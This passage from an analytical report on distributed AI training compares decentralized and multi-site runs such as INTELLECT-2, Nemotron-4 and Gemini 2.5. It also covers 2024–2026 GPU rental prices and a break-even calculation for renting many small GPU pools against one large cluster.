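Machines that failed were removed from the run and penalized. One weakness is that the contributors' machines also ran the code tests, and the described check only required reported scores to fall within set bounds, so a plausible false score could pass.

The finished model improved only slightly on its starting point:

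| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The INTELLECT-2 team attributed the small gains to the reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. This is plausible, but there was no matching run in a single cluster to confirm it. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the system works with untrusted contributors, but weak evidence that it can improve a model much.

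### Why INTELLECT-3 ran in one cluster

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 512 H200s connected by InfiniBand. The model outperformed the original developer's finished version of the same base model on all six tests in the comparison.

Several features of the project probably explain the choice. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the base model on worked examples, a synchronous job that used all 512 GPUs. Some rollouts reached 65,000 tokens, and the generators switched to new parameters partway through them. Without these switches, each step would have taken more than twice as long. The programming tasks also needed over 4,000 sandboxes, isolated environments for running untrusted code.

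During reinforcement learning, 16 servers handled training and 44 handled generation. Each generating server worked independently, and output rose in proportion to their number, so nearly three-quarters of the GPUs did work that could have been done elsewhere, without fast links. The whole cluster was only the size of one of the 283 small pools, so the run provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning needs a large cluster.

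### Generating across regions and on spare machines

Cursor's Composer 2, a programming model with 1.04 trillion parameters, is the largest example of distant generation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the job used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. After every step, the trainer uploaded compressed weight changes to a commercial storage service, and clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded them without connecting directly to the trainer. Some of these services failed during the run, but training continued. Fireworks AI, which supplied the generators and sells this setup as a service, argues that it makes scattered capacity usable. Composer 2 supports that claim for professionally run clusters under contract, but not for strangers' machines.

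Smaller experiments have used less reliable hardware. Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with generators in up to four regions. Sending only the changes to the model's weights cut the data transferred 79-fold for the 8-billion-parameter model, without losing any information. Training came within 9% of the speed they calculated for a single data centre. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a lossless reduction of up to about 100-fold.

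Failures matter much less in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In Ruan and colleagues' system, each generator has a time limit for each task. If a generator goes offline, its tasks go back to the queue and the other generators keep working. When it returns, it downloads only the changes it missed.

That makes generation a natural use for the spare machines that public clouds rent out at a discount. *Spotlight* (2026) puts their price 71.5% below that of reserved GPUs, and notes that they are scattered among many servers with slow links, so they suit generation but not training. *RLBoost* (2025) trained models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on reserved eight-GPU servers while spare two-GPU machines generated rollouts, coming and going as such machines had in real records. Large owners can also use capacity that their customers leave idle. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) mentions a system, ROSE,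 that borrows GPUs normally used to answer users.

Song and colleagues generated rollouts on RTX 5090 gaming cards and trained an 8-billion-parameter model at 33–36% lower cost than in one data centre. For a 32-billion-parameter model, using 76 gaming cards instead of ten H100s saved only 4.6%. The second comparison is more relevant because the H100 system also separated generation from training.

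### How much of frontier training small pools could take over

There is little public evidence about reinforcement learning at the frontier, and it has changed quickly. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that developers generally spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* said that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains had come from further training of that model.

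The most specific recent figure for reinforcement learning's share of computation is for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reports that Cursor's launch graphic showed about 85% of the model's total computation going to Cursor's own training and reinforcement learning, on top of an open model from Moonshot. This is probably an upper limit on the share for frontier models, since the 85% may include other kinds of training, and a company that starts from someone else's base model has no reason to do more pretraining.

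These figures measure computation, but reinforcement learning uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining, so its share of machine time is larger. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that GPUs reach 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, the same amount of computation takes twice as much machine time in reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning makes up a share s of the computation, its share of machine time is 2s / (1 + s). About three-quarters of reinforcement learning's machine time goes to generation, if INTELLECT-3's split is typical.

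| Reinforcement learning's share of computation | Its share of machine time | Generation's share of all machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 14% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 85% | 92% | 69% |

The first row guesses at what "generally small" meant in 2025, and the last row uses the Composer 2.5 figure. The middle row assumes an even split, which is plausible for a developer that also pretrains its own models. On that assumption, small pools could in principle take over about half of the machine time, with a range from a seventh to two-thirds.

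Even if scattered machines took over half the machine time, a developer would still need a cluster of the same size, because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning and would require the same GPUs. Moving all the generation elsewhere would only free those GPUs for other work sooner.

### What small pools still cannot do

Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained base model, and INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all started from models that other companies had released. Cursor chose to train its next model from scratch. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announces a much larger model, trained with SpaceXAI on Colossus 2 using ten times as much computation.

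The smallest pools also cannot hold the largest models. A model with ten trillion parameters takes up ten terabytes in 8-bit form, which would fill the memory of 125 H100s. A pool of 64 would therefore be too small, while a pool of 512 would have plenty of room to spare. The trainer would still need about 2,000 H100s connected by fast links. Song and colleagues have not yet tested their system on models above 32 billion parameters.

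Machines with different hardware can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even when their parameters are identical. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this can crash a run after several days. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny differences between machines can also send the same token to different experts. Cursor had its generators record which experts they used so that the trainer could use the same ones.

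Long tasks need computers to run them as well as GPUs. Composer 2 learned by working on real software projects, each in its own small virtual computer with a browser and development tools. Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these per cluster and start more than 500 a second. It also saves their state partway through, so that a long task doesn't have to be repeated from the start. These virtual computers can be far from the GPUs, so a small pool can leave hosting them to someone else. The model also keeps changing while a long task runs. If each training step took 25 minutes, a six-hour task would span about 14 versions of the model, and INTELLECT-3's training run discarded any rollout that spanned more than eight.

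Secrecy may be the hardest limit for companies that keep their models private. Every pool that generates rollouts holds all the parameters, and its owner could copy them. TOPLOC protects a developer from faulty rollouts but not from theft. Theft didn't matter for INTELLECT-2, because Prime Intellect gave the model away when it was finished. Cursor placed its unreleased model only with a provider under contract. A developer whose model is worth billions would have little reason to trust it to dozens of unknown owners just to save on rent.

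## Runs that join several large sites

Several of the largest developers already spread training runs over their own data centres, which means they don't have to trust strangers with the model. These runs show that one job can span several buildings and, in one test, 1,000 km. People often cite them as proof that the location of GPUs no longer matters, but the runs relied on links much faster than a small pool has, and a single company controlled each run.

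### Google's Gemini models

Google has trained models across data centres since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, says the largest, Gemini Ultra, was trained on TPUs in several data centres. Google split the model across the chips within each large group, called a superpod, and used data parallelism between superpods. Google's own network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

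Google divided the work for a later model in the same way. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the run used several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, in multiple data centres. Hardware failures interrupted it several times an hour, but elastic training let the other chips continue at about 97% of full speed while the affected group recovered. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and Google attributed nearly all the remaining time to failures.

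Google did not publish the distance or bandwidth between the sites, or compare the run with one in a single building. Epoch AI estimated that Gemini 2.5 needed 2 to 20 pods and suspected they were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on one campus. If so, the run provides little evidence about training over long distances.

One program controlled every chip in the run, which made silent errors much easier to trace. When a step looked suspicious, the program repeated it immediately and compared results from individual chips. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps this way, and 6% of the repeats exposed hardware faults. Google usually identified a faulty chip within minutes. Anyone renting GPUs from dozens of owners would need the same access to all their machines to do this.

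### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia has published the clearest measurement of how much distance between sites slows training. It trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs in one Chicago data centre, then on 1,536 GPUs there and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 km apart, and a signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds. The GPUs reached 51% of their peak speed in one data centre and 49% across two, so training was about 4% slower across two sites.

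The GPUs at each site first added up their gradients, as in a large cluster, so only the totals had to travel between sites. Nvidia also split the exchange into pieces and sent them while the GPUs were still computing, which hid most of the delay.

Nvidia did not publish the bandwidth, but a rough calculation gives a minimum. If the GPUs were H100s and each batch had 10 million tokens, a step took about 14 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each site had to send 5.4 trillion bits per step. Even if the transfer lasted the whole step, the link needed

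5.4 × 10¹² / 14 ≈ 390 Gbps

in each direction. Over a 25 Gbps line, the same exchange would take 3.6 minutes, or about 16 steps. Core Automation did train across two distant clusters at 25 Gbps, but its model had less than a tenth as many parameters.

The sites in Nvidia's test were only three times the size of a 512-GPU pool. A site therefore doesn't need tens of thousands of GPUs to take part in synchronous training if its link is fast enough for the model.

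### Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites

Microsoft has announced a much larger system that joins its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network that links them to each other and eventually to further sites, so that hundreds of thousands of GPUs can work on one job. The description fits synchronous data parallelism, although Microsoft does not say how it would divide a model between the two sites.

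Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in a 2025 conference speech that the network supports up to 400 terabits per second. Two sites that could use all of that capacity could exchange 16-bit gradients for a ten-trillion-parameter model in 0.4 seconds. The 283 pools in the worked example would need 53 minutes to exchange gradients for a model a quarter of that size.

The November 2025 announcement includes no measurement of lost speed and no example of a completed run across both sites. Microsoft did not finish its first Wisconsin data centre until June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Fairwater is good evidence of what Microsoft thinks is worth building, but not yet of how well training across the two sites works.

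Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and explains that the company built its Atlanta data centre on two floors to shorten the cables between racks. Microsoft spread its sites out despite this bottleneck because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

### Meta's experience and the cost of distance

Meta has run jobs on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since it trained Llama 4. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard and Meta, describes how these jobs divide the work. Tensor and expert parallelism stay inside one zone of a building, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and only data parallelism crosses between buildings. About 11% of all traffic travels between buildings.

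The links between buildings have between an eighth and a third of the capacity needed for all the GPUs to communicate at full speed. If each GPU has a 400 Gbps card, that leaves at least 50 Gbps per GPU. The typical delay is around 50 microseconds, which is how long a signal takes to travel about 10 km of fibre. Meta reports high GPU utilisation in these jobs but gives no figure for the loss of speed.

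Li and colleagues tested longer distances by putting spools of up to 500 km of fibre between clusters of H100s and by simulating a job on 100,000 GPUs. In the simulation, raising the delay from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, the equivalent of 200 km, made each training step 7% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism.

The same increase in delay slowed training far more when the simulated network also dropped one packet in 5,000, lengthening steps by 30% and 93%. The standard method resends everything that followed a lost packet, and on a longer link the sender detects the loss later, so it has more to resend. On Meta's own network, losses between regions are more than 20 times as common as losses inside a building. A pool on a shared internet line has much less control over these losses than a company with its own fibre.

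The best way to divide training between sites also depends on the model's design. At the lowest bandwidth in the tests, data parallelism between sites trained an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model 28% faster than pipeline parallelism did. For a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. Adding experts enlarges the gradient that replicas have to exchange, but not the activations that pass between pipeline stages. This is a problem for small pools because many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which have very large gradients for the amount of computing they need.

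Li and colleagues considered only methods that give mathematically the same result as training in one cluster. They set aside DiLoCo and similar methods until these are "production ready", partly because a method that changes the result would make it harder for Meta's model developers to find the cause of a problem.

The replicas in the runs by Google, Nvidia and Meta exchange gradients at every step, so adding sites slows training somewhat but doesn't make the model worse. The 283 small pools would have to synchronise rarely and accept some loss of quality, so these runs don't test the methods the pools would need.

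### Networks between sites in late 2026

Engineers now call such links "scale-across" networks. "Scale-up" networks join the chips in a rack, and "scale-out" networks join the racks at a site. Power is the main reason for the new category. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on links between regions.

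Meta has given the fullest description of what it has built. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes a layer of switches that joins the sites of one cluster at petabits (millions of gigabits) per second, as well as regional backbones for longer distances. That speed fits the figures from Li and colleagues, since a building with 25,000 GPUs at 50 Gbps each would need 1.25 petabits per second.

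Google Cloud announced in 2026 that it can connect 134,000 of its newest training TPUs in one data centre and more than a million across several. According to Google Cloud, the network inside one data centre carries up to 47 petabits per second, or about 350 Gbps per chip. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google promises that speed will rise nearly in proportion to the number of chips, up to a million, and that goodput, the share of computing time spent on useful work, will exceed 97%. The 97% is a design target, and Google has not said that either claim comes from a completed run.

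Equipment makers are still improving the links. In Nvidia's tests between sites 10 km apart, its new scale-across Ethernet exchanged gradients at up to 1.9 times the bandwidth of ordinary Ethernet. For links spanning thousands of kilometres, Marvell planned to send customers sample equipment later in 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*).

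### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

The most detailed public plan for a training run spread over long distances comes from Epoch AI. It asked whether a developer could train a model with 10 gigawatts of power if no single place could supply that much. The design puts data centres next to 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joins them in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre.

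Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. In 100 days they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI assumed a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion active per token, and 1.8 million updates. That leaves 4.8 seconds per update, and the plan allows at most 5% of that, about a quarter of a second, for synchronisation.

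The gradients travel around the ring in both directions at once, so each link has to carry one full gradient each way. At 16 bits per parameter and 6 petabits per second, this takes

72 × 10¹² × 16 / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds.

Signal delay adds 0.024 seconds, and the total stays within the limit. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with computing, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

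Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it is cheap next to everything else in the plan:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre | $290 million |
| Network switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Racks of GPUs | $150 billion |

The network comes to less than 0.5% of construction costs and under 0.2% of the total. These desk estimates assume that the power plants would cooperate and that the developer could get permits across many states. Even at ten times the cost, the network would remain a small part of the budget.

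The plan uses spare electricity but saves nothing on chips, since the developer buys every rack new for about $3 million each. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Using several medium-sized sites avoids some of these problems.

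Even so, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power. Separate sites mean more permits, more links that can fail and fewer options if a future training method needs more communication. Epoch sees little benefit in using 1,000 or more sites, except perhaps to hide them. It also thinks spare GPUs connected over the internet are unlikely to produce a frontier run.

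### Large sites and small pools compared

Bandwidth in the table is the total leaving a site in one direction. The Meta row is for the 98,000-GPU job across four buildings that Meta described in its work on failures. The Meta and Nvidia bandwidths are the rough minimums calculated above.

| | Sites | GPUs per site | Gbps per site | Gbps per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design | 23 | 161,000 | 12,000,000 | 75 |
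| Meta's job | 4 | 24,500 | 1,200,000 | 50 |
| Nvidia's test | 2 | 1,536 | 390 | 0.25 |
| Worked example | 283 | 512 | 25 | 0.05 |

A pool in the worked example has about a thousandth of the bandwidth per GPU of Meta's buildings. It has a fifth of what Nvidia's test needed, but that test trained a much smaller model. Each pool would need about 3,400 Gbps to exchange 16-bit gradients for a 2.5-trillion-parameter model at every step.

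A single pair of optical fibres could easily carry that, but digging a trench costs the same whether it serves 512 GPUs or 161,000. At Epoch AI's price of about $53,000 per kilometre, a 4,800 km route past all 283 pools would cost around $1,800 per GPU, excluding switches, compared with about $110 per GPU for the network in Epoch AI's design. Leasing existing fibre could be much cheaper where it runs past the buildings that house the GPUs, and Microsoft reused some older cables in its network. But renters can't choose where the pools are, and few would pay for a new cable to machines they might lose in a few months.

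### Whether the same software will help smaller developers

Tools built for the largest companies do spread to others. Nvidia has put its multi-site methods into Megatron-Core, a software library that other developers use for training, and Meta is releasing open-source versions of its new protocol for moving data between GPUs. If this continues, a start-up in a few years could use, for free, tools that took Google or Meta years to develop.

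At least one smaller company, the GPU cloud provider WhiteFiber, has joined two data centres 83 km apart into one logical cluster, according to DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*. Haim (2026), in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, calls it the first commercial long-distance deployment of its kind. DriveNets supplied the network and has an interest in promoting it, but the claim is plausible. Nvidia's test had already worked at twelve times that distance, with about 1,500 GPUs at each end.

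So the counterargument holds for companies that own a few medium-sized sites and can get fast fibre between them. They will be able to run bigger jobs than any one of their sites could hold. They will still be far from the frontier, because it would take 94 sites the size of those in Nvidia's test to reach the 145,000 H100s in the worked example. The largest companies can also use the same software to join much bigger sites.

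Synchronous training software does little for pools of GPUs connected by ordinary business internet lines, because it can avoid waiting for a transfer only if the transfer finishes while the GPUs are still computing. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google has tested at 2–5 Gbps between regions, could help these pools more. If Google or another large developer used it to train a frontier model, small developers would have a method already tried at full scale, but they would still have to find the machines and persuade their owners to take part.

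## Market records and estimates of what could be gathered, and at what cost

In 2024, after H100 rental prices collapsed, small pools of GPUs were easy to find. By early 2026 they were very hard to find. The shortage eased in November 2026, but at the end of the year the rental market is still tighter than in 2024.

### Rents from 2024 to 2026

Most GPU rentals are private deals, so advertised prices are a poor guide to what people pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The table shows hourly rents for one H100, taken from the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Each range covers the middle half of prices.

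| Period | One-year contract | By the hour, without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.85–3.15 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.20–3.00 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.20–3.00 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | sold out |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | sold out |

The midpoint of the one-year H100 rental range rose almost 40% in five months, from $1.70 to $2.35, although Nvidia was already selling a much faster chip. SemiAnalysis attributed the rise largely to AI agents, image and video generators, and open models, which need many GPUs just to serve their users. When the firm looked for eight servers of H100s or H200s (the H200 is equally fast but has more memory), half the providers it asked had sold out. Some customers renewed two- or three-year-old H100 contracts at the original price.

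Rental prices were still rising in the autumn. Nebius, a GPU cloud, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17–21% on 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (2026). In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written news item, Nvidia told investors in November that multi-year renewals for chips of the H100's generation cost twice the original rent and that clouds were running at full load. Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that its chips are scarce.

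Then rents for newer chips began to fall. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis's finding that contract prices for the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, dropped 10% in November, the first monthly fall for most types of contract. On 28 November a B300 cost $10.85 an hour and a B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, cost $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) shows B200 rents still 48% above their late-August level.

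The fall came from new supply. 华尔街见闻 lists an Nvidia programme with several smaller clouds that will add more than 600 megawatts, mostly on contracts of one to three years. About 300 megawatts more became available when new American export rules affected overseas tenants. At SemiAnalysis' rate of 24,000 GPUs per 50 megawatts, the combined total of roughly 900 megawatts equals about 430,000 Blackwell GPUs, with the computing speed of roughly a million H100s.

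Some of the surplus resembles that of 2024. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups with too many servers were quietly trying to rent them out (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). If that continues, small pools of GPUs could become cheap again in 2027.

### What small and large blocks cost

SpaceX rents out both small and large clusters, so we can compare their prices directly. Until November it asked $15 to $15.50 an hour per Blackwell GPU in a small cluster. It then cut the price to $10–12, about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Small clusters had therefore been more expensive than large ones, the opposite of what Cheah found in 2024, and now cost about the same.

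Small clusters may again be renting at a discount to large ones. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in early December that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with good networks. He said they were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs that did not need fast networks, according to IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026). SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk benefits if customers expect to pay more. But Gavin Baker, an investor, also said that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough, even when they offered more than November's prices (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026)).

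Musk's remark about networks matters for scattered training because each pool still needs a fast internal network. Most of the clusters that are getting cheaper may lack one.

### The largest blocks available at short notice

For most of 2026, large blocks of GPUs were available only to buyers who committed for years. Nearly all new capacity went into contracts of up to five years, and typical deals for AI developers covered 24,000 to 48,000 Blackwell GPUs. Most large GPU cloud providers want at least a one-year contract and prefer two or three.

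华尔街见闻 reports that by December a buyer could book 20,000 GB300s (B300s in racks of 72) for use from February 2027. SpaceX was also offering a cluster of about 50,000 H200s from early 2027 because Anthropic apparently did not plan to renew its lease. The asking price was about $5 an hour per GPU, 23% below the market rate according to Parekh.

Either block has the computing speed of about 50,000 H100s. If SpaceX rented all its H200s to one customer, that customer could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about 290 days for $1.7 billion, or in half the time and at half the cost if 8-bit arithmetic worked equally well. Anyone with that much money can therefore look for a single large cluster before trying to combine hundreds of small ones.

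The biggest rental contracts can be short. Google pays $920 million a month under a contract that runs until June 2029. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but after early 2027 the contract can end on 90 days' notice. Large renters can therefore lose their machines too, although they get much more notice than renters of spare cloud machines.

Even a single owner can struggle to join unlike clusters. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX instead rented the whole site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

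### How many GPUs are idle

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how many GPUs sit idle in companies' own server rooms. The opinion piece *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) puts the share at 95%, but such figures can mislead because a GPU can be idle most of the time without being free for a training run of several months. A GPU that works for one hour in twenty is idle 95% of the time, but its owner may need that hour every day and at no fixed time. A GPU counted as idle may also be waiting for data or holding a model in memory for the next user.

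Sellers of GPU-sharing software have a reason to quote high figures for idle time, and rents are a useful check on those figures. An owner who left an H100 unused for a year would give up about $24,000 at October's rent. Some owners might do so because their data is confidential, their networks are poor or finding tenants takes work, but the same problems would keep their machines out of a scattered training run.

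A sold-out cloud can still contain idle chips, because customers may not be using all the GPUs they have reserved. SemiAnalysis heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters. It also found that customers renting GPUs by the hour kept them even after prices rose, though some probably did not need them all the time.

### The world's stock of chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centre had about 300,000, just under 2% of that stock. The 145,000 H100s in the worked example would have been less than 1%.

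Both figures are out of date. JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and another 23.3 million in 2027. If the average chip shipped in 2026 is as fast as one or two H100s, the stock is now very roughly 32 to 48 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or 3–5% of the stock, so the largest site seems to have grown faster than the stock as a whole.

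The world has enough chips for many frontier training runs, but most already have a use. Epoch AI acknowledged that a project using scattered chips could reach only a fraction of the total, and looked to two other networks for an idea of how large that fraction might be.

### Are Folding@home and Bitcoin fair comparisons?

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculated that 100 days at this rate would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to its estimate of GPT-4's training compute and a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's.

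It is a good precedent for recruiting people who already own hardware but a poor one for training, because each volunteer's computer could simulate its own piece of the problem and barely needed to communicate. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) also warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that its FLOP count does not carry over directly to AI, because training is a very different kind of computation. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the project's peak would last 100 days.

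Gaming cards have become much faster since then, but slow home connections would cancel most of the gain. Folding@home had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. A modern card on a 200 Mbps line could do about 4.6 × 10¹² useful FLOP per second in an uncompressed pipeline, so 280,000 of them would complete about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, half of Epoch AI's figure. The total could be many times higher if hundredfold compression worked at this scale, which nobody has tested.

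An estimate based on Bitcoin mining is much larger. Miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the network pays the winners in new coins. Epoch AI multiplied the network's total speed, 943 units, by one mining company's cost of $30 million per unit, which put the network's cost at about $30 billion. It estimated that the same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

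The conversion from money to computing is reasonable. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $48.7 billion for the 1.29-gigawatt Colossus campus and its 670,000 chips. At that price, $30 billion would buy 0.8 gigawatts of capacity and about 410,000 chips.

But the comparison is not evidence about idle machines, because miners bought special-purpose chips that cannot train a model, and bought them because the network paid them. Bitcoin shows how much equipment scattered owners might buy if training paid as well as mining. Scattering also doesn't make mining less efficient, since a miner's machines work equally well alone. If those 410,000 AI chips were in 800 pools of 512, Epoch AI's rule for replicas would cut the effective computation by a factor of 3.7, to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would still exceed Grok 4's total, though not Nesov's estimate for the largest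 models of 2026.

IREN, the mining company whose costs Epoch AI used, now also rents out GPUs, and SemiAnalysis lists it alongside clouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius. So at least one large miner moved into AI as an ordinary cloud provider rather than by joining a scattered network.

From the two comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that the largest scattered networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but would probably not catch up with the frontier this decade. The 30-fold figure fits the speed of 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second implied by Covenant AI's later paper, but not the 9 × 10¹⁷ that Epoch AI gave for Covenant AI's network, because Folding@home's peak was less than three times the latter. The range is best read as a guess about how many owners might join, and 3,000-fold growth would require an incentive as strong as Bitcoin's.

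### A break-even example

Suppose a developer can rent one cluster of 145,000 H100s for $5 per GPU-hour, SpaceX's asking price for its equally fast H200s. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 100 days and cost about $1.7 billion. How cheap would pools of 512 H100s have to be to be worth renting instead?

Under Epoch AI's rule, the computation needed grows 1.5 times for each eightfold rise in replicas, or as n^0.195 for n pools. So n pools do as much useful work as n^0.805 pools would without a penalty. If the pools also lose a share f of their paid hours, beyond what the large cluster loses, the developer needs

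n^0.805 × (1 − f) = 283

With f = 0, n is about 1,110, or 3.9 times as many pools as without the penalty. The two options cost the same when

rent = $5 × 283 / n − c

where c is the cost of links and staff per GPU-hour. As a rough assumption, take $10,000 a month for each pool's 25 Gbps line and one engineer on $400,000 a year for every four pools. The line comes to 3 cents per GPU-hour and the engineer to 2 cents.

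The table shows the highest rent at which the pools would still be worth using. A 20% loss is between Covenant-72B's overhead of about 5% and INTELLECT-1's loss of about 40%.

| Penalty for many replicas | Pools, no hours lost | Break-even rent | Pools, 20% of hours lost | Break-even rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | $4.95 | 354 | $3.95 |
| Small, if it keeps shrinking as models grow | 320 | $4.37 | 400 | $3.49 |
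| Epoch AI's rule | 1,111 | $1.22 | 1,466 | $0.92 |
| Charles and colleagues' combined formula | 1,603 | $0.83 | 2,146 | $0.61 |

The result depends mainly on the penalty for many replicas. Without it, the pools can cost almost as much as the large cluster and still break even. Under Epoch AI's rule they must cost less than a quarter as much, and under the combined formula less than about a sixth. Losing 20% of the hours lowers the break-even rent by a fifth to a quarter. Links and staff barely affect it. Even if they cost ten times as much, the break-even rent would fall by only another 45 cents, though that would be a large drop in the last two rows.

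In October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, 55% of the large-cluster price in the example. At that rent, with no penalty and 20% of the hours lost, the pools would cost $1.2 billion and save the developer about 30%. Under Epoch AI's rule they would cost $5 billion, almost three times as much as the large cluster. Even in 2024, when the cheapest small clusters rented for about $1 per GPU-hour and Cheah expected large ones to cost at least $2.90, the discount was too small to make the pools cheaper under Epoch AI's rule.

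The 55% figure may also overstate today's discount. Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 for the H200, more than twice the October rent for the H100, which is equally fast. The H200's larger memory hardly justifies that gap, so the two figures probably come from different kinds of deal. SpaceX's prices for Blackwell chips show no discount, and at equal rents the pools lose money in every row.

A patient developer could do better by using fewer pools for longer. Under Epoch AI's rule, 283 pools would finish in 300 days and use three times as many GPU-hours as the large cluster, so they would break even at about a third of its rent per GPU-hour. But 300 days is about ten months, and Epoch AI thinks a developer should wait for better chips if a run would take more than nine. Larger pools would help more, because with about 4,100 GPUs in each, the developer would need 84 pools and could pay around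 42% of the large cluster's rent per GPU-hour.

Whatever the penalty, the companies that have tried scattered training so far cannot afford a scattered frontier run. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised a combined $145 million, about an eighth of the cost of the $1.2 billion run.

### How a large buyer changes the price

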